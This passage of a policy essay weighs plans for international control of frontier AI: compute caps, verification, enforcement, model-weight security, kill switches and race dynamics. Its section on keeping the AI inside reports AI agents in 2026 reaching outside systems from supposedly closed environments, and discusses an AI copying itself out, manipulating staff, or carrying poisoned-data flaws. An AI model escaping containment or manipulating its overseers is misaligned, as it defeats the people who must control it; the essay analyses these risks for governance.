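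Another option is offline licensing, in which each chip would stop or slow down after a set number of operations until its owner obtained a new licence. An international authority could then pause large training runs around the world by refusing to issue licences. Chipmakers would have to build the feature into their products, and a cheat might learn to forge the licences. MIRI's team cites a 2024 estimate that mechanisms strong enough for use between wary states would take two to five years to develop. The team knew of no significant progress in the following year. For now, verification would depend on inspectors with physical access.

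Checking how people use a finished model, such as for AI research, is much harder than checking training. In August 2025 MIRI's team thought models were not obviously good enough at research for this to matter much, but warned that verification would become harder as they improved. Companies have since released much stronger models, so governments that signed the treaty now would probably need to control the use of models as well as their training.

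An exclusive right would add another difficulty because countries that gave up frontier training would want proof that the central project was keeping to its own limits, and the project would be least willing to show outsiders its most advanced work.

### How a fixed cap erodes

A compute cap weakens as algorithms improve. Suppose each year researchers learn to reach the same capability with a third of the compute. After two years, an unchanged cap permits 9 times (3 × 3) as much effective training as it did at the start. If the yearly improvement is sixfold, the cap permits 36 times as much.

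MIRI's team takes the threefold rate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Their 95 per cent confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, or a yearly improvement of 1.8 to 5.3 times. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that the rate was about fourfold a year. Sixfold progress would be faster than these estimates, but Ho's data ended in 2023, and AI systems may have sped up the research since then. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues credit a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold saving in compute.

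DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times MIRI's cap. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, a developer could train a model as capable as R1 within the cap after about 15 months. If it falls sixfold a year, that would take about nine months. To offset two years of progress, the coalition would have to lower the cap to 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP at the threefold rate or 2.8 × 10²² FLOP at the sixfold rate. The largest cluster that could escape monitoring would then shrink from 16 H100s to fewer than two at the threefold rate, or less than half of one at the sixfold rate. Governments would soon be inspecting powerful home computers, which MIRI's team considers undesirable even if it is possible.

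Gains in training efficiency would erode higher compute caps too. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, but after two years in which training efficiency tripled annually, it could do equivalent training in about 130 days. With sixfold annual gains, it would need about a month.

The MIRI treaty would therefore restrict not only compute but also research into more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, methods of spreading training across many sites, and better AI chips. Its technical body could lower the caps immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

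Restricting research is a logical response to erosion, but it is the hardest part of the treaty to enforce. A large training run needs a building full of chips, while developing a new algorithm may take only a few people and ordinary computers. The team cites American laws on nuclear secrets as a precedent, but officials began to restrict nuclear research before it became a large commercial field. A central project would also make the problem worse, because it would presumably keep finding more efficient methods, and a single leak could give outsiders several years of progress.

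No cap can take back models that developers have already released. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of them had published the weights. The MIRI treaty would not try to recall these models but would limit further training to 10²³ FLOP. Someone with 16 H100s, the largest cluster the treaty would leave unmonitored, could exceed that limit in about ten weeks.

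Popa-Fabre and colleagues estimated that open models trail closed ones by roughly half a year or more. If that gap still holds, a ban would leave the public with the capabilities that leading companies had about that long before the ban began. Each month of delay in starting the ban would add about another month's progress to the openly released models, which nobody could recall.

### The plan to put atomic energy under international control

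Governments considered a similar scheme at the start of the nuclear age. In March 1946 a committee chaired by Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, published a report by advisers led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory, was the main scientific influence on the report.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report argued that inspection alone would fail. If countries owned their own uranium plants, each would suspect the others of making bombs, and inspectors would have to work out what every plant was actually for. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control uranium mines and own the plants that made bomb material. Countries could do safer work under licence. Any dangerous plant outside the Authority would be illegal, whatever its owner claimed to be doing. MIRI's rule on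 undeclared clusters follows the same logic, although MIRI would leave the chips with their current owners.

The Authority would also have spread its plants among many countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, the seizure would warn other governments, which would still have plants on theirs. The report relied on this warning and included no system of punishment.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a version of the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban and destroy atomic weapons and settle the controls afterwards. He also refused to give up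 the veto. The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet participation. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The veto was probably not the main reason the Baruch Plan failed. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and the plan would have opened his country to foreign inspectors while the United States kept its weapons for an unspecified period. He also had reason to expect that America's friends would dominate the Authority it would create. The US navy's tests of two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the talks, did little to reassure him.

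The order of concessions would be just as difficult for AI. If an American-led project had an exclusive right to frontier training, China would have to stop while the United States continued through the project. The Chinese government could easily see this as the Soviet government saw the Baruch Plan. MIRI's proposed outright ban is fairer in this respect because both countries would have to stop, but the United States would lose its lead.

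Other features of the nuclear case apply less well to AI. In 1946 the American government owned every large plant that made bomb material, whereas private companies in many countries now own millions of AI chips. The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two thirds each year, while the plutonium needed for a bomb does not, and a trained model can be copied over the internet. On the other hand, AI chips have fewer suppliers and usually become obsolete within a few years, so an embargo could gradually weaken a country that could not make its own. Governments now also have satellites and long experience of inspecting one another's weapons. Under the START I treaty of 1991, inspectors made hundreds of visits to American and former Soviet sites in the first few years.

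### Punishing a breach

MIRI's team proposes an agreement that would give the two most powerful members a veto. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would have to agree unanimously before inspectors could demand access to a suspected site. The host country would then have to admit them within 24 hours. Either power could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, or a finding that it had broken the agreement.

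The treaty makes up for this by letting each country act alone. If a member had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, it could begin with sanctions and visa bans, then sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb the data centre. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop. The other members would agree in advance not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression, although the council could review it afterwards.

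Milder penalties such as sanctions would take effect too slowly to stop a breach. A government that expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s could pass the 10²⁴ limit within three hours. MIRI's team deliberately set the limit well below the level it considers dangerous, so a breach would not mean immediate disaster, but nobody knows how much time would remain. The team considered destroying all AI chips, which might force a violator to spend a decade or more rebuilding the industry, but decided to keep them because people could still use them to run existing models safely.

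Restricting access to chips would be the strongest peaceful way to put pressure on most states that refused to join. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make them, though outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries. Under Belfield's version, a country could import chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation. MacAskill's scheme would reward countries in good standing with money and trade as well as chips. These measures would work well against a country with no chip industry, but China is building one, and a complete embargo would give it more reason to hurry.

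Military threats also depend on the target. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and the United States followed nine days later, so a threat to attack a smaller country's data centre would be credible. Attacking a nuclear power would be far more dangerous. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the other nuclear powers did not stop them by force. An attacker could also hit the wrong building. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that no longer existed, and a data centre can be harder to identify than a weapons plant.

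The most credible threat the United States and China could use to enforce a ban on each other is probably to resume frontier training. Each would keep the agreement as long as it expected to lose more from an unrestrained race than it could gain by cheating. This could work if both governments feared superintelligence and could verify that the other had stopped its large training runs. The threat would be much weaker if one side had an exclusive right to develop advanced AI, because its project would still be running and the other side would have less to lose by starting its own.

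## Whether the models and the site can be secured

A ban on outside training would achieve little if outsiders could steal the project's models. A central project therefore has to keep thieves out, stop its own staff from giving secrets away, and keep its AI systems from reaching the outside world. Governments have decades of experience guarding secret sites and vetting the people who work there, but almost none containing AI systems.

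### Five levels of security

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five levels of security, each based on the strongest attack that a system should usually withstand. The definitions draw on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government.

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
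| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state agency on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | A leading state agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

An organisation at SL5 would store its weights on a network with no outside connection and supervise everyone who came near them. It would make its own hardware and software or buy them from extremely reliable suppliers. It would protect the weights with eight independent layers of security, compared with four at SL4. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. The experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no defence would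 seriously hinder a state that made the theft a top priority.

Since then, running a finished model at SL5 has come to look more realistic. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that engineers could build a facility to do this today with proven technologies, including links that physically carry data in only one direction. Such a facility would suit a project that wanted to release a finished model in stages, but it would not be enough for a laboratory still developing one, because researchers there constantly change the code, bring in data and examine the results.

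*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) also covers development. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose contributors include senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft concentrates on the tasks that take longest, because nobody can add secure buildings and chips at short notice.

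Under the draft, the weights would stay in enclaves, each inside a single building, and the equipment would physically limit how much data could leave. This limit helps because a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, which is too much for anyone to memorise, as the think tank IAPS's report *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out. If a model takes up 2 terabytes and its enclave lets out 10 gigabytes a day, a thief who had beaten every other defence would still need 200 days to copy it.

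The same limit would hinder the project's own researchers. Sites that share a training run have to exchange updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues warn that such runs might become impossible, or depend on couriers carrying encrypted drives. Staff would also have to test and approve all code before it ran inside an enclave, and review outside data before anyone used it. No frontier developer is known to work this way, so it is hard to estimate how much this would slow research.

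Government standards are less ambitious so far. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, makes recommendations that a law firm's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), calls basic. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo) proposes a national programme to develop the missing hardware, software, buildings and staff procedures.

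### Weaknesses in American data centres and companies

A government that took over today's data centres would inherit their weaknesses. Harris and Harris (2025) investigated these weaknesses for the consultancy Gladstone AI in *America's Superintelligence Project*. Over 12 months they interviewed more than 100 people, including AI researchers, former intelligence officers, data-centre builders and constitutional lawyers. They also toured a data centre with former special forces operators.

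American data centres rely on Chinese factories for much of their electrical equipment, which someone could tamper with before delivery. One Taiwanese company makes about 70 per cent of the controller chips used to manage servers. A former intelligence official said that the only guaranteed defence was to control every step from the mine to the finished building. Moving even the critical production to the United States or its allies would take years.

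The buildings were also vulnerable to sabotage. One of the operators identified an attack that would cost about $20,000 and could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for at least six months. Preventing it would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Sabotage can also lead to theft, because a project that lost its secure building might have to continue in a less secure one. A security expert who works with the leading companies estimated that reaching SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years, and that SL5 would almost certainly require new buildings.

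Staff can leak ideas as well as weights. Researchers told Harris and Harris that some single insights could make training ten times as efficient, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes. If efficiency triples each year, as MIRI's team assumes, a tenfold gain is worth about two years of progress. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways for such knowledge to escape, and some of it could leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Limiting outgoing data can't stop staff from sharing what they remember. If the project had an exclusive right to frontier training, leaking a tenfold efficiency gain would have much the same effect as raising everyone else's compute cap tenfold.

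Outsiders cannot check much of the Gladstone evidence because most of the witnesses are anonymous and Harris and Harris blacked out many passages. They also want the United States to keep a lead over China and delay Chinese AI, which may affect how they judge the threat. Their claim that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American company rests mainly on the opinions of former officials, although they cite some public cases, such as that of a former Google engineer who passed trade secrets to Chinese firms. Their findings on buildings and equipment are more convincing because the SL5 Task Force also concluded that secure facilities need years of preparation.

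### One target or several

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson ask whether merging the Western companies would make their models safer from theft. A merged project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer models to protect. It would also have more money than any single company and better access to government help.

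But a merged laboratory would be a more valuable target, so rival states would probably attack it harder and sooner, perhaps before its defences were ready. It might also employ more people in more buildings than the separate companies would. Governments could protect the companies without merging them. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that the weights would be harder to steal but that attackers would try harder, and they do not know which effect would be larger.

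A supporter of a single project can reply that a thief only needs to succeed once. If five companies each have an independent 20 per cent chance of losing a frontier model in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is 67 per cent. Merging them into one project would reduce the risk unless the extra attention from attackers more than tripled the project's chance of a theft. In practice the advantage would be smaller, because one flaw in shared hardware or software could expose all five companies. The supporter can add that if China already treats these companies as priority targets, a merger would not make it try much harder.

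These replies treat every theft as equally bad. But a thief who robbed the merged project would get everyone's best ideas, rather than the model and methods of just one of the five companies. Sabotage is a clearer argument against a merger. If one company lost its main data centre for six months, the others would carry on, but a project with a single site would stop. The delay would be a disaster for a project trying to stay ahead of China, but less of one for a laboratory like MAGIC, which is supposed to be willing to wait.

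Hadshar and Davidson also expect a merger to protect model weights better against weaker attackers than against China, which could respond to better defences by trying harder. The security case for a single project is therefore strongest for people who mainly fear a terrorist group with a stolen model. Aschenbrenner worries most about Chinese spies, so he has less reason to expect a merger to solve his problem.

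### The spies at Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project tried to protect a sealed site from a determined state and failed. Los Alamos stood on a remote plateau in New Mexico, behind fences and armed guards, and censors read the mail. Even so, at least four people who worked there passed secrets to the Soviet Union:

- Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who arrived with the British team in 1944, described the plutonium bomb in detail.
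- Theodore Hall, an American physicist who joined the laboratory at 18, approached the Soviets on his own initiative.
- David Greenglass, an American army machinist, sketched parts of the bomb for a spy ring run by his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg.
- Oscar Seborer, an American army engineer, escaped public notice until historians identified him in 2019.

The first Soviet bomb closely copied the American design, and historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. The four spies didn't have to break in, because their jobs gave them access to the secrets. Hall later explained that he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb. Someone inside a superintelligence project might likewise fear a monopoly on AI, and a background check might not reveal it.

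Secrecy also slowed the work. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted scientists to know only what their own work required. Oppenheimer persuaded him to let scientists at Los Alamos discuss problems freely, which helped them work faster but also gave Fuchs a wide view of the project. An AI laboratory would face the same choice between secrecy and speed, and its stolen secrets would be easier to use because a new training method needs no factories.

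Three of the four spies were Americans, so an all-American staff would not have kept the bomb secret. But Fuchs does illustrate a danger of shared projects. British officials had cleared him despite reports that he was a communist, and the Americans relied on their judgement. A multinational laboratory would be only as safe as its least careful member's vetting unless it investigated everyone itself, but some governments would not let foreigners investigate their citizens.

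Staff might also take their knowledge home. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German uranium-enrichment venture. He took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan, which used them to make material for nuclear weapons. Pakistan was not a member of Urenco, so choosing members carefully would not have prevented the theft.

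The number of staff may matter more than their nationality. If each employee had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a spy, a site with 300 staff would have a 26 per cent chance of employing at least one, and a site with 3,000 would have a 95 per cent chance. Excluding foreigners would also deprive the project of much of its talent. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at the leading companies were born abroad. Rejected experts can also help a rival. The United States deported the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen in 1955 on suspicion of communism, and he went on to lead China's missile programme.

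MacAskill acknowledges in his plan for Forethought that involving more countries could make security harder. But it would also give countries less reason to steal, because members would share the results and outsiders who attacked the project would lose their good standing.

### Split weights and shut-down switches

The country that hosts an international project could seize it. MacAskill would guard against this by splitting the model weights, so that six of the nine founders would have to agree to decrypt them, and by giving every founder switches that would shut down the data centres.

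Forethought suggests dividing control of the weights with Shamir's Secret Sharing, a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The project would encrypt the weights with a secret number, the key, and split the key among the countries. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three countries should be able to recover it. The project chooses a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each country one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and reveal the 7, but a line through a single point could cross the axis at any number. To require six countries out of nine, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine. A real system would use much larger numbers and special arithmetic, so that five countries together would learn nothing about the key.

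Splitting the weights already works while they are in storage. Protecting them in use is harder, because chips normally have to decrypt weights to work with them. During training the weights also change constantly, often for months, so the host would have usable weights in its buildings much of the time. Confidential computing could help, since the chip would decrypt the weights internally and hide them even from the machine's owner. In 2024 RAND called this promising but not ready for production. Thiergart and colleagues find that current AI chips still fall short, and that chipmakers do not design them to resist physical attack. A host government could examine the chips for as long as it liked, so splitting the weights would not yet stop it from copying a model in use.

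Even if the chips were perfect, a host that seized the project could keep the researchers, code and computing power on its soil and train a new model. Splitting the key would give the other members time, but it would also mean that any four founders could lock everyone out by refusing consent or losing their parts of the key.

Anyone who controls a data centre can switch it off today. It is harder to let a foreign government do so against the host's wishes, because the host's soldiers could quickly disconnect an ordinary switch. A better design would make the chips stop unless they received regular approval from abroad, as in Bostrom's scheme, but the host could try to alter them. Harris and Harris wrote in 2025 that tamper-proof remote shut-down was years away.

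A remote switch also conflicts with a sealed network, because the network would have to accept signals from nine capitals. A one-way link would stop data from leaving by that route, but attackers could still try to send something harmful through it. If any single founder could shut everything down, a rival could halt the project by winning over or deceiving just one of the nine governments.

MacAskill mentions a milder version that the United States might accept more readily, in which each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only its own. If the United States owned the half on its territory, it could break the agreement and still keep half the computing power.

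Half might be enough, and MacAskill would put the rest in other founding countries. But under the draft SL5 standard, distant sites could hardly share one training run, and intelligence specialists told Harris and Harris that the links between such sites would also be too vulnerable. The project might therefore have to do its largest training runs in one country, which would then hold the newest model.

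The switches would not affect weights that the host had already copied to private data centres, or undo what an AI had done before the shutdown. Partners might also hesitate to use them if their own hospitals and companies depended on the project's AI. The switches would protect the partners most before there was a powerful model to copy.

### Keeping the AI inside

During 2026, AI agents at several companies reached outside systems from environments that were meant to be closed. These incidents show that skilled developers can be wrong about whether an environment is closed. They do not prove that a sealed site would fail, because none of the environments was a purpose-built SL5 site.

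Cutting the site off from outside networks would remove the easiest routes, and a limit on outgoing data would slow an AI that tried to copy itself as much as it would slow a thief. Thiergart and colleagues therefore treat a misbehaving AI as a kind of insider threat, although their first draft contains no measures specific to it. The comparison is imperfect because security officers can look into a human insider's past and threaten prison, whereas an AI may run as thousands of copies and works inside the enclave that holds the weights.

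The project also exists to use what its AI produces, so code, designs and advice have to leave the site. Staff might not be able to check everything they took off the site. Harris and Harris would forbid anyone to use a highly persuasive model alone, in case it manipulated them. They expect containment to block some escapes and give early warning, but doubt that it would hold a true superintelligence with its own goals for long.

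An attacker could also give the model a hidden flaw without entering the site, by tampering with its training data. Thiergart and colleagues want people and software to screen all outside data, but acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably detect sophisticated tampering.

Under a plan like MAGIC, a site founded in late 2026 would probably have to wait until 2028 or 2029 for SL5 buildings and chips, or keep dangerous models in less secure ones. While it waited, it could work on models that companies already sell, whose theft would matter less. Its members would also have to assume that some of its discoveries would leak, and lower the limit on training outside the site after each major advance without waiting for evidence of a theft. Even a secure site would still need proof that its models were safe.

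## Whether a central project would slow the race, and why states would join

The companies that build frontier AI would have less reason to cut safety tests short if they were merged into one project, because they would no longer fear being overtaken by one another. If the project also pooled their chips and researchers, it might move further ahead of foreign rivals and could use part of its lead to proceed more cautiously. Aschenbrenner makes this argument for a national project, and MacAskill makes it for an international one.

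Hadshar and Davidson, in their Forethought paper on merging the Western companies, think extra time would help most between the arrival of human-level AI and superintelligence, when AI first threatens humanity's survival and safety work is especially valuable. MacAskill thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a time would help enormously. Oddly, this argument implies that speeding up now could reduce racing later, since a developer with a long lead has room to slow down.

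### How long the lead would be

Hadshar and Davidson doubt that a merger would lengthen the American lead over China. China might merge its own developers in response, perhaps more efficiently than the United States. It might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. The merged project would probably be more bureaucratic than the companies it replaced, and it might produce fewer new ideas because fewer separate groups would be working on the problem.

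Much depends on these reactions. Suppose, for example, that the leader is 24 months from AGI and its rival is 30 months away, a lead of six months.

| Effect of the merger | Leader reaches AGI | Rival reaches AGI | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merger | 24 months | 30 months | 6 months |
| Only the leader becomes 1.5 times faster | 16 months | 30 months | 14 months |
| Both become 1.5 times faster | 16 months | 20 months | 4 months |
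| The leader gains nothing and the rival becomes 1.25 times faster | 24 months | 24 months | 0 months |

The rival can cancel the benefit with a smaller improvement than the leader's. If the leader becomes 1.5 times faster, the rival only has to speed up by about 36 per cent to bring the lead back to six months.

The date when the rival reaches AGI matters as well as the lead, because a leader that spent its whole lead on safety would have to finish by then. If only the leader speeds up, that deadline stays 30 months away, so the merger adds no time overall. It moves eight months from before the leader has AGI to afterwards, which could be a good exchange because researchers could then study the real system. But if both countries speed up, the deadline is only 20 months away and everyone has ten fewer months to prepare.

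A longer lead also helps only if the leader is willing to use it. Hadshar and Davidson warn that a government that had founded a project to beat China would find it politically hard to pause at the crucial moment. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on China not attacking before the United States has finished. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting its safety rules, or disarm it without unbearable losses. The American government would also have to care about those rules, and Rendall and his co-authors see little sign that the Trump administration does.

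Competition between domestic companies can also improve safety. According to Forethought, companies may examine one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and make safer products if customers want them and can tell which ones are safer. Merging the companies into one project would weaken these incentives, and teams inside it might still race one another. A government could instead keep the companies separate and require a central body's approval before anyone trained a much more capable model.

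Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that a merger would intensify the race with China and do little to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. They hold this view tentatively, because China might not have enough chips to respond and regulation might fail to restrain competing companies. They also put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Someone with a higher estimate would care more about ending the race between Western companies.

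### Fewer chances of disaster

A merger could make the world safer even if it did not extend the lead, because each independent project is another chance of disaster. Rendall and his co-authors describe a related problem, the "unilateralist's curse", in which several developers can each take the same dangerous step and the least cautious one determines whether it happens.

Suppose five Western projects and one Chinese project each consider a training run that is too dangerous to carry out. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 47 per cent. Merging the five Western projects leaves two developers and reduces the chance to 19 per cent. A fiercer race would cancel this benefit only if it raised each remaining project's chance of error to about 27 per cent. These figures are invented, and the real benefit would be smaller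 if the developers tended to make the same mistakes.

The argument also assumes that one failure anywhere would be catastrophic. If well-behaved AI systems could find and contain a dangerous one, extra projects would add defenders as well as risks. If attacking is much easier than defending, as it may be with engineered diseases, a single failure could be catastrophic and fewer projects would be safer. This seems a better argument for a merger than the promise of a longer lead, because it could still hold if China responded strongly.

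### Sabotage by rivals

China might sabotage a central project as well as speed up its own work. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that rivals would sabotage any project that sought a monopoly on advanced AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. A country whose rival was close to superintelligence would fear that the rival might lose control of it, or keep control and use it to dominate everyone else. Either fear would be a reason to disable the project before it succeeded.

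The attacks could escalate in steps. Spies would find out what the project was doing, and then hackers or insiders would quietly corrupt its training data or weights so that an expensive run produced a poor model. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Open cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply would come next, and finally missiles, though they think missiles would probably be unnecessary. Putting the data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Saboteurs could also attack it during construction.

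Hendrycks and colleagues propose that the great powers preserve this mutual vulnerability, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited missile defences in 1972. Governments would build large data centres far from cities and make clear which provocations might lead to which kinds of attack. Inspections would help them tell a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary chatbot service.

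Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looked harmless. Leaders might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it was too late to intervene. One of Hendrycks's own examples supports this doubt. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Still, Rendall and colleagues accept that a government might risk war if it could see that its rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion.

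Covert sabotage and cyberattacks are more plausible than missile strikes, but better security could make them less effective. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that deterrence would then depend on the threat of missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. A central project that reached security level 5 could therefore leave a frightened rival with only violent options, because it would keep out hackers and saboteurs. Hendrycks and his co-authors want strong protection against terrorists who might steal model weights, while leaving the great powers able to disrupt one another's projects, but many of the defences that stop terrorists would also stop the great powers.

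The threat of sabotage counts most against a national project or an alliance that excludes China. The Chinese government would probably see MacAskill's enterprise, with its unusually large training runs, as a bid for monopoly if China were left out. China would have less reason to attack a project it had joined and could inspect.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments understand this. If both assumptions hold, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival. It would leave the project alone only if it did not grasp the danger, did not know about the project, or expected to win the race itself. But supporters already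 assume that governments understand the danger, the data centres would be too large to hide, and if China had a real chance of winning, the United States could lose.

An American project that avoided war would still have to control a system powerful enough to defeat the world's strongest armies. The people who controlled it could also threaten democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman therefore think both countries would prefer that neither built superintelligence.

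They describe this situation as a trust dilemma. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race only if the other races. In their illustration, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. (Read in the usual order, their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make holding back best in every case, but their text makes the intended meaning clear.)

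Suppose one country thinks there is a probability *p* that the other will hold back. Its expected score is 10*p* if it holds back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, if it races. Holding back is better when *p* is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent. On these numbers, an agreement could survive even if inspections were quite unreliable. Katzke and Futerman argue, without this calculation, that the worse a race would be compared with mutual restraint, the less trust each side needs.

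Other scores give a very different answer. If winning alone were worth 9, each country would need to be more than 50 per cent confident in the other. If it were worth more than 10, the situation would become a prisoner's dilemma. If winning were still worth 2 but being left behind scored −50, the required confidence would be 86 per cent. A government that feared domination most, as the argument for racing assumes, might well score the outcomes this way. It would then need much better inspections than the original numbers suggest.

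Katzke and Futerman also describe a hypothetical case in which the United States would race. In this case, it believes there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. A government that cared mainly about national survival would choose the smaller risk, even though losing control would endanger all of humanity.

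Hendrycks and colleagues expect a voluntary moratorium to fail without verification and the threat of force, because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about verification because satellites could easily see the necessary data centres, though they concede that better algorithms or training spread across many sites could change this. Both developments are already making a ban harder to enforce. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

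The trap does not apply to someone who expects AI to bring large but gradual military gains. If the gains were gradual, rivals could keep up, and a government could compete without giving them a reason for war. But it would also have less reason to create an emergency national project.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They do not yet see secrecy and technology controls on the scale of the nuclear arms race, and they note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports. If they are right, an American project founded to win such a race might start one. They suggest sharing solutions to the alignment problem instead, because every country benefits if its rivals keep control of their AI. The United States did something similar during the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised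 use of nuclear weapons.

### What might persuade the United States

An international project would also have to offer the United States something it could not get alone. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, lists several incentives. Other countries would share the cost and secure the supply of chips. Foreign researchers might be more willing to help if AGI would not leave their own countries powerless. Leading American researchers might accept strict security more readily in an international project than in a purely national one. Partners would also make it harder for one person or group to take control.

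The most convincing reason for the United States to join is the supply of chips, because companies in allied countries make equipment that it cannot quickly replace. Sharing the cost is less attractive, because private investors now carry most of the cost of frontier AI. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The eight smaller founders would together own 15 per cent of the enterprise and invest in proportion, so they would pay about $150 billion, while the United States would pay about $520 billion. Limits on abuse of power would benefit the country, but they would restrict the president who had to sign the treaty.

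MacAskill also lists threats that other countries could make if the United States refused. Most of these threats look weak given conditions in late 2026.

| Threat | How credible it looks |
|---|---|
| Withhold chips or chip-making machines | Fairly credible if suppliers act together, but slow to take effect and open to American retaliation |
| Supply China instead | Weak, because it would endanger alliances on which the suppliers depend |
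| Ban citizens from working on American AI | Weak, because many of the researchers already live in the United States |
| Close markets to American AI | Moderately credible for a large market like the EU, though its own businesses would suffer |
| Build a rival AGI project | Weak for now, but stronger if AGI is decades away |
| Attack American data centres | Hardly credible from allies; from hostile states, cyberattacks are likelier than missiles |

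MacAskill admits that many of these threats are far from likely today, but argues that governments might behave very differently if they thought superintelligence was close and feared losing all their power. That is plausible, but the same belief would give the United States more reason to keep the technology to itself.

He also replies that the threats need not be very credible, because the United States would give up little and keep control of most decisions. But his plan would put half the project's computing power abroad, let foreign governments switch off data centres, and require their consent to deploy a model. A president could easily see these as large concessions.

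He suggests that a few democracies agree on terms among themselves before approaching Washington. Otherwise, the United States could bargain with them one at a time. It might, for instance, offer the Netherlands guaranteed access to American AI in return for continued supplies of chip-making machines. The other allies would then lose one of their best means of persuasion.

### What the allies, China and the companies would gain

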